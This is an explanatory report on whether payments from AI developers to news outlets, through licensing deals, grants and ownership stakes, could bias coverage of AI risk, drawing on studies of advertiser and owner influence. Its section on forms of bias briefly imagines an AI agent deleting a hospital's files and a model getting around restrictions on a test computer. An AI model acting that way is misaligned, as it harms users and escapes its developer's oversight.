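# Do Financial Ties Between AI Developers and Newsrooms Bias Reporting on AI Risk?

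## What money passes between AI developers and newsrooms, and what would count as bias?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, pay news organisations for their work. They want journalism for two reasons. News archives are a useful part of the enormous collections of text used to train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots also look up recent articles when someone asks about current events, because a model on its own has little information about what happened after its training.

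The same news organisations cover these companies' new models, the companies' claims about them, and AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted against its developer's or user's instructions. Most people hear about such events from the news or not at all. If developers' money changes what outlets publish, voters and lawmakers get a distorted picture of how capable and how safe the systems are.

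A financial tie is any payment, shared ownership or legal claim that gives a news outlet a monetary stake in a company it covers. An outlet is tied if it has a financial tie to the company in a given story, and otherwise untied. The same newspaper can therefore be tied when it writes about OpenAI and untied when it writes about Anthropic.

### Licensing deals

The largest sums pass through licensing deals, in which an AI developer pays a publisher to train on its articles or show them in AI products. The earliest deal with a news publisher on a running list kept by Press Gazette, a British trade publication, dates from July 2023, when the Associated Press (AP) licensed its archive back to 1985 to OpenAI. By September 2026 Rob Kelly, who hosts a show about media and technology, had logged 99 AI content deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future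 of publishing* (2026). Some of the sellers, such as the review site Yelp, are not newsrooms.

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and the New York Post, has the largest reported deals. In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay it a reported $250 million or more over five years. Newsday reported that the companies would not discuss the deal's value. The figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which was reporting on its own parent company, and it includes credits for OpenAI's technology as well as cash (The Japan Times, 2024). In March 2026, Meta signed a deal with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year for at least three years.

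Most other contracts are private. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) gathered what they could about them from company filings, announcements and press reports. The table combines their figure for Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) with the main amounts on Press Gazette's list.

| Who pays whom | Signed | Reported amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
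| OpenAI to News Corp | May 2024 | Over $250m across five years, partly in credits | The Wall Street Journal, owned by News Corp |
| Meta to News Corp | March 2026 | Up to $50m a year for at least three years | The Wall Street Journal |
| Amazon to The New York Times | May 2025 | $20m to $25m a year | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI to Dotdash Meredith | May 2024 | $16m a year | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
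| OpenAI to the American Journalism Project | July 2023 | $5m in cash, up to $5m in credits | Press Gazette |
| OpenAI and Microsoft to the Lenfest Institute | October 2024 | $10m | Press Gazette |

Other contracts are smaller. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year, and the British magazine company Future described its OpenAI deal as "not financially material".

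Payment terms vary, and they affect how easily a developer could use money as leverage. An executive at People Inc. called its contract with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", as Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. A flat fee doesn't depend on what the publisher prints, at least until the contract expires. Amazon pays Reach, the owner of the Daily Mirror, according to how much of Reach's content Amazon's products use. Yahoo has taken out a collective licence, which covers many publishers and also pays by use, according to Deck (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. Under a pay-by-use contract, a publisher's income can fall without anyone cancelling the contract, because the buyer's software selects the articles. A collective licence puts an intermediary between the developer and the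 publishers, which should make it harder to punish one outlet.

In December 2025, Google started a pilot programme with The Guardian, The Washington Post, Der Spiegel and others. Press Gazette believes the programme involves cash but no licence, and notes that people in the industry compare it to Google News Showcase, an earlier scheme that distributed at least $1 billion to publishers and that many saw as a way of buying goodwill.

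Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, wrote in October that the big agreements between AI developers and newsrooms seemed to be slowing down. Two more came to light the next month. Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue, Wired and The New Yorker, had a multi-year deal with Meta. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, bought election-night polling data from the AP; until then, it was the one large AI company that had not paid a news publisher for content. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, cited the trade magazine Adweek for the Anthropic news, and Adweek relied on two unnamed people. Neither deal's price is public.

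### Grants, sponsorship and ownership

Small newsrooms rarely get licensing money. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that the market for training data remained largely limited to high-profile news sources and to companies that can bundle a lot of content. Local and non-profit outlets get gifts and free software instead.

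OpenAI is the biggest corporate donor. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, put its cash gifts to US newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, several times what Microsoft or Google gave in grants. That figure excludes further one-off gifts. OpenAI gave the money through its own fund and two charities, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. A reader who sees "supported by the Lenfest Institute" under an article may therefore not realise that the money came from an AI developer. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, discloses that both charities have hired him as a consultant.

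AI developers also give newsrooms software. OpenAI (2026) offers the more than 50 outlets that the American Journalism Project supports access to ChatGPT and credits for building their own tools on its models. It also helps fund a training programme that has served over 165 newsrooms outside the United States, and gives more than 400 subscriptions to students and staff at two American journalism schools. It doesn't state the dollar value of any of this support. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that credits create lock-in, because leaving becomes expensive once a publisher has built its systems around one developer's models. They don't measure the effect, but lock-in is familiar in the software industry, and it can make credits worth more to the recipient than their face value.

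Sponsorship and advertising are harder to measure because publishers seldom reveal how much a single advertiser spends. Microsoft gave the news site Semafor a "substantial" but unspecified sum in 2024 to sponsor an AI-assisted news feed. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, promised publishers a share of the advertising revenue from answers that draw on their articles.

Ownership can run in either direction. OpenAI bought the technology talk show TBPN, while DMG Media, the publisher of the Daily Mail, invested in ProRata, an AI company that runs a search tool on licensed articles. DMG Media therefore gains if ProRata does well. A developer's investor can also fund a newsroom. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer when it sponsored Semafor, so Semafor's sponsor had a stake in how the public saw OpenAI.

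### How much the money matters to those who get it

The payments look small next to a large publisher's revenue. OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp about $50 million a year, roughly 0.6% of the company's $9.03 billion revenue in the year to June 2026. Adding a full year of Meta's maximum payment brings the total to 1.1%. Amazon's payment to The New York Times is between 0.8% and 1% of the newspaper's parent company's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion.

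Profit, not revenue, is arguably the right comparison, because the articles already exist and selling a second use of them costs almost nothing. Kelly, who once ran a licensing business, calls such income "gravy" and suggests that OpenAI's $50 million may exceed the profit of most of News Corp's individual publications. News Corp reported earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of $1.63 billion. The two developers' $100 million a year would be about 6% of that, if all of it is profit and the credits count as cash.

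The group total also doesn't show which divisions receive the money. Much of News Corp's revenue comes from property listings and books, which have no newsroom. Its News Media unit, which includes the Australian titles, had revenue of $574 million in the June quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a year at that rate. AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026) reported that licensing had helped. If both developers' payments went entirely to this unit, they would make up more than 4% of its revenue. The true share is lower because part of the licensing income goes to Dow Jones, the division that publishes The Wall Street Journal.

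Other recipients depend more on this kind of income. People Inc. made $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. The AP earns most of its revenue from licensing, chiefly from its long-standing business of selling news to other organisations, and its customers now include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Even a tiny sum may determine whether a post exists at a local newsroom. The Lenfest money pays for each chosen newspaper to employ one specialist for two years. Tofel seems right that the money may be material to newsrooms but isn't to OpenAI. By his account, the company spent about as much on a single congressional primary in Manhattan as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years.

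### What would count as bias

Bias here means a difference between what an outlet publishes and what it would have published about the same events without the financial tie. If Y₁ is the coverage with the tie and Y₀ is the coverage the outlet would have produced without it, the bias is Y₁ − Y₀. A flattering article about OpenAI in a newspaper that OpenAI pays is not, by itself, evidence of bias, because the writer may have been just as impressed without the payment. Harsh coverage can be biased if it would have been harsher without the tie. A tie can also make coverage more negative, since an editor anxious to look independent might treat a paying company more roughly than other companies.

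The departure can take four forms, which a study would have to look for in different places.

- **Omission** is leaving out, shortening or burying a story that an outlet without the tie would have run. Suppose a reporter obtains records showing that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, deleted a hospital's appointment files. The editor asks for one more source, then another, and the story never appears.
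- **Prominence** concerns where and when a story runs. It covers the burying kind of omission, which a simple count of articles would miss. The hospital story appears at full length, but late on a Friday, deep in the business section and with no alert to readers' phones, although a similar failure by an untied company led the home page a month earlier.
- **Slant** is a difference in tone or framing that favours one party, given the same facts. A model finds a way around the restrictions on a test computer. One headline has it escaping its developer's controls, another has the developer catching a flaw in routine testing. Both can be accurate.
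- **Choice of sources** decides whose judgement readers hear. In a report on a new model's capabilities, the outlet quotes the developer's chief scientist and an investor and doesn't call the independent laboratory that got weaker results.

Slant is the easiest of the four to study because researchers can look for it in the published text. To detect omission, they need a list of events from another source, such as court filings or an incident database, so they can check which ones an outlet did not cover.

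### Why a simple comparison misleads

Nobody can observe Y₀, the coverage a tied outlet would have produced without the money. Comparing how favorably tied and untied outlets write about OpenAI is not a reliable substitute, because the two groups would differ even if no money had changed hands.

Newsrooms that license their work to AI developers may cover AI differently from other newsrooms for reasons unrelated to the money. Subscribers to a financial newspaper want to know which companies will grow, so its AI coverage will dwell on products and profits with or without a licence. A large newsroom can afford reporters who cover only AI, and they may produce more investigations and more product news than a small newsroom that relies on agency copy. The consultant David Buttle told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could be especially useful to Meta, which is building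 shopping features into its AI assistant. Product and lifestyle magazines tend to write about AI as something to buy, and they did so before Meta paid them.

Outlets with and without licences may also be in different countries. Denmark's news publishers negotiate with technology companies as a single body, which has failed to agree terms with OpenAI. No Danish outlet therefore has an OpenAI licence, while Le Monde in France does. If Danish papers turned out to be more critical of OpenAI than Le Monde, the cause might be the lack of licensing money, the dispute over terms, or something unrelated in Danish politics.

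The companies also choose whom to pay. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. So comparing OpenAI's partners with everyone else largely means comparing market leaders with smaller rivals. Cause and effect could even be reversed, because a developer may prefer to sign with outlets that already cover it favorably, and publishers who think well of AI may be more willing to sell, while others sue over copyright.

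An outlet without a deal with an AI developer may be hoping for one. News Corp's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company was in advanced talks with several more AI companies. If both having a deal and hoping for one soften coverage, a comparison of tied with untied outlets will understate the effect.

Researchers have two main ways around these problems. The first is to look for a natural experiment, an event that changes the money for reasons unrelated to the outlet's own coverage. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) describes a candidate from the years before AI licensing. In 2023, Google paused licensing arrangements with California news outlets in response to a proposed state law that would have made it pay for news. Nothing particular the outlets had written about Google prompted the pause, and outlets in other states kept their arrangements. A researcher could check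 whether Californian reporting on Google changed once the money was in doubt. The experiment would be imperfect, because the bill also gave Californian publishers a new reason to be angry with Google.

The second is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a group that was not. Suppose that 40% of an outlet's stories about a developer are critical before a licensing deal and 30% are afterwards, a fall of 10 percentage points. The developer may just have had a quiet year, so the researcher looks at similar outlets that signed no deal. If their share fell from 44% to 40%, those 4 points are the best guess at what would have happened anyway, and the remaining 6 are the estimated effect of the deal. Permanent differences between the groups, such as readers' tastes and location, cancel out because they are present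 both before and after.

The method still assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the deal. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The assumption is less reliable than usual for AI licensing. Five publishers (the Financial Times, Dotdash Meredith, News Corp, Vox Media and The Atlantic) announced agreements with OpenAI between 29 April and 29 May 2024, so anything else that affected big English-language publishers that spring would also show up in the result. Talks also begin months before an announcement. If editors grow careful during the negotiation, the "before" period already contains part of the effect and the method will underestimate it.

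Comparing one outlet's coverage of different AI developers helps with some of these problems. News Corp takes money from OpenAI and Meta but has announced no deal with Anthropic. Its readers, size and location are the same whichever company it writes about. If its treatment of OpenAI softened after May 2024 relative to its treatment of Anthropic, and other newspapers showed no such shift, that would rule out most of the rival explanations.

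### When softening a story pays

Whether money should be expected to change coverage at all depends on what an outlet stands to lose either way. An outlet gains by softening a story when

**p × V > R + C**

Here V is the money at stake, and p is how much publishing the story in full raises the chance of losing it. R is the reader revenue lost by softening the story, and C is the reputational harm from softening it: damaged trust, resignations, and embarrassment if a competitor finds out.

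News Corp's contract with OpenAI, for example, has about two and a half years to run at the end of 2026, so V is around $125 million before any renewal. If one damaging investigation raised the chance of losing that money by one percentage point, p × V would be $1.25 million. Suppose that softening the story would lose the publisher a thousand subscriptions at $400 a year. R is then $400,000, and the decision depends on whether C is more than $850,000. If the investigation raised the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, p × V would be $12,500, and no sensible publisher would soften the story. The result is very sensitive to p, which is also the quantity we have the least information about.

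The historical evidence on p is mixed. The Tow Center recounts that Facebook stopped renewing its news licences in 2022 and that Google cut back in 2023, so technology companies do withdraw money, and quickly. But Google's threats followed proposed regulation, Facebook's retreat came from a change of business strategy, and neither was a response to an unwelcome article. That suggests p is low for any one story and higher for sustained support of laws that a developer opposes. Contracts also keep p low, since a fixed fee is hard to stop halfway through a term. Grants lack that protection, and Tofel warns recipients that the money could stop at any time and likely will eventually.

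R and C depend on whether anyone notices that a story was dropped or softened. If every competitor is running the story, an outlet that leaves it out looks foolish and its readers learn the facts elsewhere. Softening the headline or placing the story lower on the page does the outlet much less harm. If the outlet drops an exclusive, readers won't notice because they never knew the story existed.

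This calculation can affect coverage without an order from the developer or the publisher. Editors read about their employer's deals and can work out which investigations would make the next renewal awkward. Tofel says he has faith in editors' independence from funders and has seen it in action many times, but he adds that the more money is on offer, "the greater the temptation not to bite the hand offering it." An editor who gives in may just decide that a story isn't quite ready, leaving no written record of the reason.

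## Does advertising change what news outlets report?

News outlets have sold advertising to companies they cover for much longer than they have licensed articles to AI developers, and advertising has supplied up to 80% of American newspapers' revenue, so researchers have had far more to measure. A newspaper that runs a carmaker's advertisements and has to report a fault in the carmaker's brakes is in much the same position as one that licenses its articles to OpenAI and learns of an AI incident at the company.

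Peter Oborne, chief political commentator of the Daily Telegraph in London, resigned in 2015 and accused the paper of playing down tax scandals at the bank HSBC, one of its largest advertisers. He said that HSBC had suspended its advertising after a Telegraph investigation, that the paper had discouraged critical stories about the bank ever since, and that a former Telegraph executive had called HSBC "the advertiser you literally cannot afford to offend". In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2017) mention the affair and look for the same behaviour across American newspapers.

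### Car safety recalls

It is usually hard to tell whether a newspaper is pleasing its advertisers or its readers. In a town with many Ford owners, readers may enjoy good news about Ford, and Ford has reason to advertise there. The local newspaper would then carry more Ford advertising and more favourable articles about Ford, even if the advertising had no influence on its editors.

Car recalls help distinguish the influence of advertisers from that of readers. A manufacturer recalling cars over faulty brakes wants as little publicity as possible, while owners want to know whether their car is safe. The law requires the manufacturer to notify owners and repair the fault for free, but many letters never reach people who bought the car second-hand or have moved. Newspaper articles also tend to include facts that the letters leave out, such as how many vehicles have the fault and how many people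 it has injured or killed. If newspapers write less about their own advertisers' recalls, readers' preferences can't easily explain it.

The data cover more than 1,800 recalls by nine manufacturers between 2000 and 2014, and about 13,600 articles in 115 daily newspapers. Kantar Media, a research firm, estimated advertising spending by measuring the space each advertisement took up and pricing it at the newspaper's listed rates. On average, a manufacturer spent $102,300 a month in each newspaper. The authors counted an article if it contained the words "safety" and "recall" and the manufacturer's name. They checked the language in five of the newspapers and found many words like "problem" and "deaths" and little praise, so an extra article was nearly always bad publicity.

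The raw numbers point the wrong way. Newspapers that carried more of a manufacturer's advertising wrote about its recalls more often, because manufacturers advertise where many people drive their cars, and those people want to read about recalls. To deal with this, the authors gave every pair of newspaper and manufacturer its own baseline. In effect, they compared the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's coverage of Toyota after two years of heavy Toyota advertising with the same newspaper's coverage of Toyota after two years of light advertising. In simplified form, they estimated

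**coverage = θ × log(advertising in the previous two years) + controls + pair baseline + month effect + error**

Coverage is 1 if the newspaper ran at least one article about the manufacturer's recalls in a given month, and 0 otherwise. The controls are the manufacturer's share of cars in the area, the number of vehicles recalled, and the number of articles the newspaper publishes in a year. The month effect removes anything that affected all newspapers at once. θ changes from positive to negative when each newspaper-manufacturer pair has its own baseline.

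With all controls included, θ is −0.0027. Because advertising is logged, doubling it lowers the chance of any coverage in a month by 0.0027 × ln 2, or about 0.2 percentage points, from a base of 7.1%. With fewer controls, the paper's estimate of the drop is as high as 0.7 points.

This effect is small. If all nine manufacturers doubled their advertising in all 115 newspapers, about 71 of the 1,035 newspaper–manufacturer pairs would have recall coverage in an average month, instead of 73. Even a hundredfold difference in spending, such as $10,000 versus $1 million over two years, would lower the chance of coverage by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. *Newspapers report on car safety recalls less when manufacturers advertise more* (2020), a press summary from Carnegie Mellon University, quotes study co-author Ananya Sen calling the bias "robust" and possibly "quite dangerous",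 but gives no figure for its size.

The estimate has also changed a great deal. In a July 2017 draft, Beattie and colleagues reported that 10% more advertising made coverage 35% less likely, but three months later they replaced that with the much smaller figures. The direction of the result stayed the same, and Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) kept the main conclusions in the version published in the journal Management Science.

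Nearly all of the average effect comes from manufacturers that spent more than the median, and for the others the effect is indistinguishable from zero. When a large advertiser's spending rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much spending typically varies, the average newspaper publishes 24% fewer articles about that advertiser's recalls. The same amount of spending also reduced recall coverage more for the three American manufacturers than for the foreign ones.

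The estimated effect of advertising on the chance of an article is about 2.4 times as large for serious faults as for minor ones. The authors classed problems with parts such as the engine, brakes, airbags and steering as serious, and problems with seats, door latches and sunroofs as minor. The estimated effect is also about 3.5 times as large for recalls that affect an above-median number of vehicles as for smaller recalls.

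One possible reason advertising reduces coverage of serious recalls more than minor ones is that a brake recall does more damage to the manufacturer than a sunroof recall, which makes silence worth more, even though readers also have more use for the news. In the paper's model, a manufacturer offers advertising in exchange for silence, and the newspaper weighs the offer against lost subscriptions. The manufacturer will pay to keep only serious recalls quiet if those are damaging enough and the minor ones are not. The difference may also arise because newspapers probably write little about sunroofs whether or not anyone advertises, so there is less coverage to lose.

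The authors also studied 54 recalls of more than a million vehicles each. Newspapers that had recently received more advertising than usual from the manufacturer were less likely to write about the recall, and the gap was widest in the month after the recall. The authors suggest that a newspaper may feel obliged to announce a very large recall but not to keep writing about it.

Advertising in the six months before a recall made no difference, and neither did advertising from more than two years earlier. The effect came from advertising in between, and for the same total spending, it was stronger when a manufacturer had spent steadily each month. There was also no sign that manufacturers punished newspapers for critical coverage or rewarded them for keeping quiet. These findings fit a newspaper going easy on a long-standing customer better than they fit a payment to bury a particular story.

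It is much less certain that the missing articles led to more deaths. The authors compared road deaths by state, manufacturer and month. Months with more recall articles generally have more deaths in that manufacturer's cars, perhaps because crashes prompt reporting. This link was weaker, though still positive, in the month after a manufacturer announced a recall. The authors call this suggestive, which seems right. They accounted for differences between states and between manufacturers, but not for how many of each manufacturer's cars are on each state's roads, and a state with more Fords will have more deaths in Fords whatever its newspapers print.

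### Smoking, climate change and corruption

Cigarette companies had at least as much to fear from the news as carmakers. Okie's *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles* describes three cases from the mid-1980s. The Ladies' Home Journal removed every reference to smoking from an article it had commissioned on women's health. The New Republic commissioned a piece on how cigarette advertising affected the press and then decided not to print it, and the editor of The Atlantic turned down a proposal for a similar one. The editors denied that advertising influenced these decisions. Magazines often drop articles, so it is hard to prove the editors wrong from individual cases.

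*Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) looked at 99 American magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. In a given year, 11.9% of the magazines without cigarette advertisements published an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3% of those with them. After adjustment for other differences between the magazines, the odds of publishing such an article were 27% lower in magazines with cigarette advertisements, but the margin of error ran from 58% lower to 30% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

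The results for women's magazines are much clearer. The figures were 11.7% without cigarette advertisements and 5.0% with them. The adjusted odds were 87% lower for magazines with the advertisements, although the margin of error was again wide, from 31% to 98%.

The result for the whole sample was also clearer when cigarette advertising was measured as a share of advertising revenue instead of a simple yes or no. A magazine with the average share of 6% was 38% less likely to cover the risks of smoking in a given year than one with no cigarette advertising, with a margin of error of 18% to 55%. That makes sense if editors care more about how much cigarette advertising they could lose than whether they have any, since a magazine with one cigarette advertisement a year counts as a "yes" but has little to lose.

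These studies mostly compare different magazines, and magazines choose their advertisers as well as their articles. A publisher who cares about health might both refuse cigarette ads and run articles about lung cancer. The adjustments can remove only the differences that the researchers measured.

Graham Beattie, who co-wrote the recall study, found a similar pattern in climate coverage. According to Beattie and colleagues' summary of that work, which covered 52 American newspapers, advertising from high-carbon industries reduced reporting on climate change and made its tone more sceptical. So advertising may slant coverage as well as reduce it. Readers' preferences are harder to rule out as an explanation here than with recalls, because people who work in a coal or oil town may themselves prefer sceptical coverage.

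Governments also buy advertising, and some have openly used it to reward and punish news outlets. In December 2002, the Argentine newspaper Río Negro reported on a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising that month. In 2007, Argentina's Supreme Court ruled that this had violated the newspaper's right to free speech.

*Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) studied Argentina's four main national newspapers from 1998 to 2007. It compared how much front-page space each newspaper gave to federal government corruption scandals each month with how much the government spent on advertising in that newspaper. An increase of one standard deviation in advertising, about 260,000 pesos a month, was associated with a reduction in corruption coverage of 0.23 of a front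 page per month.

Part of the raw relationship between advertising and coverage reflected political alignment. Left-wing presidents gave more advertising to the left-wing Página 12, which gave their scandals less space, and right-wing presidents did the same with Ámbito Financiero, a financial paper. That pattern could have arisen without money influencing coverage. Comparing each newspaper only with itself under the same president shrank the relationship by more than half but didn't eliminate it. The figure of 0.23 comes from this stricter comparison.

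Government advertising had no measurable relationship with how much space newspapers gave to scandals in the church, the police, trade unions and a movement of unemployed protesters. The government had less reason to want those scandals kept quiet. This makes it less likely that newspapers ran fewer stories about scandals of any kind in months when the government happened to advertise more.

After accounting for politics, there was no dependable link between advertising and two other measures: how many scandals a newspaper was first to report, and how many it had still not reported after a competitor had. Newspapers with more government money gave scandals less space but were not consistently slower to report them.

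Sales figures for the two largest papers, Clarín and La Nación, may explain why. Delaying a report on a scandal by four months was associated with a loss of about 780,000 copies, the same loss as cutting coverage by 0.43 of a front page. Four in five scandals never took up that much space. If those correlations reflect cause and effect, a paper doing a favour would usually have lost fewer sales by shrinking a story than by delaying it for four months.

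However, the list of scandals came from the newspapers' own front pages, so it omits any scandal that all four kept off the front page. The recall study doesn't have this problem, because its list of recalls came from the federal road safety agency.

### Recommendations and publicity

Advertisers also want good publicity, which an outlet can provide without hiding anything. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) examines recommendations of mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it. It compares three personal finance magazines with two national newspapers from 1997 to 2002. In 1996, editors at all three magazines had told Kiplinger's Personal Finance that advertisers had no influence on what they published.

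Money magazine printed an annual list of 100 recommended funds. In an average year, 84% of the companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in Money had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7% of the companies that hadn't advertised there. Most of that difference arose because big advertisers run more funds. But each fund from a heavy advertiser was still more than twice as likely to make the list, at 3.0% against 1.3%.

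A good fund company might both advertise more and deserve more recommendations. The study therefore controlled for factors an editor would plausibly use to choose funds, including past returns, fees, size and ratings from the research firm Morningstar. It also controlled for the company's advertising elsewhere, to test whether advertising in Money specifically made Money more likely to recommend the company's funds. To show the size of the effect, the study predicted which funds each magazine would have recommended with and without the influence of advertising.

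| Publication | Share of its advertising revenue from mutual funds | Recommendations that change without the influence of advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | 23% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 22% |
| Money | 15% | 8 or 9 of the 100 funds |
| The Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No effect found |
| The New York Times | 1.1% | No effect found |

The contrast between magazines and newspapers fits the idea that an outlet favours only advertisers it depends on, but the articles compared were of different kinds. The magazines recommended funds to their readers. The Wall Street Journal column was a daily news item that mentioned funds when a manager left or gave a quote, and The New York Times column was an interview with one fund's managers. Editors have less freedom with news than with a list of recommended funds, so the format may explain why no bias was found in the newspapers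 as much as their finances do.

The magazines seem to have been more willing to praise advertisers than to shield them from criticism. Advertisers' funds received slightly fewer negative comments in Kiplinger's and SmartMoney, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Readers lost little money from the bias. A positive mention in one of the magazines brought a fund about 7% to 8% more money over the following year, so readers acted on the recommendations. But the funds listed because of advertising did about as well as those left off because of it. With thousands of similar funds available, an editor could usually find a decent one from an advertiser. Readers of Kiplinger's and SmartMoney would still have done better with a list of the cheapest funds than with the real lists. A newspaper that leaves out an AI incident or a brake fault, by contrast, can't offer readers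 an equally good substitute.

Reuter had earlier found a weaker result in wine reviews. As Reuter and Zitzewitz describe it, he compared Wine Spectator, which takes advertising, with Wine Advocate, which doesn't. Wine Spectator scored advertisers' wines slightly higher than other wines that Wine Advocate had rated the same. Wine Spectator says it tastes wines blind, but about half of the difference arose because it gave some advertisers' wines a second tasting. The rest may reflect different tastes in wine.

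The same paper mentions a null result that is closer to investigative reporting. Miller looked at companies that American regulators had found guilty of accounting fraud and checked whether journalists were slower to expose those in the 15 industries that advertise most. Journalists were no less likely to break stories about these companies. Miller acknowledged that the test was blunt, because it used advertising by industry and couldn't show which company advertised in which outlet. A newspaper could have protected its own advertisers without the test detecting it.

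In Italy, advertising seems to have increased coverage of the companies that bought it. According to Beattie and colleagues, Gambaro and Puglisi studied 13 companies and six newspapers and found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company that bought more advertising from them, especially after it issued a press release. In the United States, carmakers' advertising reduced coverage of recalls. A simple count of articles can therefore mislead in either direction, because more stories help an advertiser when it has a product to launch but hurt it when it has a defect to explain.

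### When advertisers have more influence

An advertiser's share of revenue matters in the tobacco and mutual fund studies, but the evidence from Argentina fits this pattern less well. In April 2004 the government supplied 29% of Página 12's advertising and under 5% of Clarín's. The link between advertising and coverage was statistically significant at Clarín but not at Página 12, where the estimate was larger but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

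Advertisers that provide a small share of a newspaper's revenue can also have close personal relationships with its staff. Beattie and colleagues found that large newspapers' coverage of car recalls responded to advertising from national manufacturers, while small newspapers' coverage responded to advertising from local dealers. They suggest that a dealership's owner and a small newspaper's staff are more likely to know each other, which makes an unspoken understanding easier to maintain. However, a manufacturer's advertising in one newspaper had no detectable effect on recall coverage in another newspaper with the same owner.

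Newspapers gave less coverage to heavy advertisers' recalls in metropolitan areas with one or two newspapers, but advertising had roughly no effect in areas with more than two. Competition for readers probably explains some of this difference, because an advertiser who wants to keep a recall out of the news has to persuade every newspaper in the area. But areas with three newspapers differ from areas with one in many other ways, so competition may not be the whole explanation.

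Competition for advertisers has the opposite effect. Craigslist, a website with free classified advertisements, reached different American counties in different years and took income away from newspapers. One estimate puts their losses at $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. The recall study used difference-in-differences to compare newspapers in counties that had Craigslist with newspapers in counties that didn't. In the years studied, car advertising had no clear effect on recall coverage before Craigslist arrived. Afterwards, newspapers wrote less about the recalls of manufacturers that advertised more.

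The change appeared only at newspapers that had employed a classified advertising manager in 2000, a sign that classifieds had been important to their business. So the newspapers that lost the most income from other sources became more protective of their remaining advertisers, even though the carmakers had done nothing new.

### How much of this is cause and effect?

None of these studies assigned advertising at random, and some make a stronger case for a causal effect than others. The Craigslist result is the closest to a natural experiment, because the website's arrival had nothing to do with how a newspaper covered Toyota. It shows that losing other income makes a newspaper more responsive to its remaining advertisers, but doesn't directly measure the effect of an extra dollar of car advertising, since manufacturers still chose where to spend.

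Suppose the controls missed some local enthusiasm for Toyota that raised both Toyota's advertising and readers' interest in its recalls. The main recall estimate would then understate how much advertising reduces coverage. To bias the estimate, most other hidden influences would have to change over time within a single newspaper's relationship with a single manufacturer. The result held in tests of several possible influences, including national advertising campaigns and television coverage of the recalls.

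Reuter and Zitzewitz looked at mutual fund companies that started or stopped advertising. Companies that began advertising in Money in the six months before its annual list were more likely to appear on it than those that didn't. Companies that stopped advertising in Kiplinger's got fewer recommendations afterwards, but the evidence for that was weak. A company may start advertising because it has a promising fund to sell, so these tests don't settle the question either. Reuter and Zitzewitz also checked whether the recommended funds went on to do unusually well, which would have suggested that editors were responding to quality that wasn't captured in the data. They found that the funds did not, and concluded that advertising influenced the magazines, "either consciously or subconsciously".

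Di Tella and Franceschelli more cautiously claim only a correlation. Coverage might be affecting the advertising, because a government might not want its advertisements next to articles about its own corruption, or because a scandal might sell so many newspapers that private advertisers fill the space. In their data, changes in advertising tended to come before changes in coverage, which is some evidence against both explanations. But advertising in earlier months had no separate effect once they accounted for the current month's, whereas the American car advertising took at least six months to affect coverage. Unlike American carmakers, the government gave editors in Buenos Aires a reason to hurry, because they could expect it to react within weeks, as it had in Neuquén.

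## Do owners change how their outlets cover the owners' businesses?

Research doesn't consistently show that owners influence coverage more than advertisers do, although one would expect them to. An unhappy advertiser can take its money elsewhere, while an owner can also replace the editor, cut the newsroom's budget or close the outlet. Owners' interests predicted newspapers' editorial positions perfectly in one study but made no difference in another.

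### A law worth billions to broadcasters

In February 1996 the US Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Many newspapers belonged to companies that also owned television stations, so some newspaper owners stood to gain a great deal from the Act while others did not. Their newspapers were all reporting on the same law.

One part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on owning television stations. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared newspapers whose owners would benefit from this change with newspapers whose owners would not, and found substantial differences in how they reported it.

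Another clause gave existing broadcasters free use of extra airwaves, which the federal regulator valued at between $11 billion and $70 billion. Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader and a candidate for president, called it "corporate welfare" and held up the Act for more than a month. Snider and Page (1997), in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, searched a database of more than 100 newspapers for editorials about the clause and calculated how much of each owner's revenue came from television. Among the newspapers that took a position, all those whose owners made less than 20% of their revenue from television opposed the clause, and all those above 20% supported it. Opinion columns leaned the same way, but chance could explain that difference.

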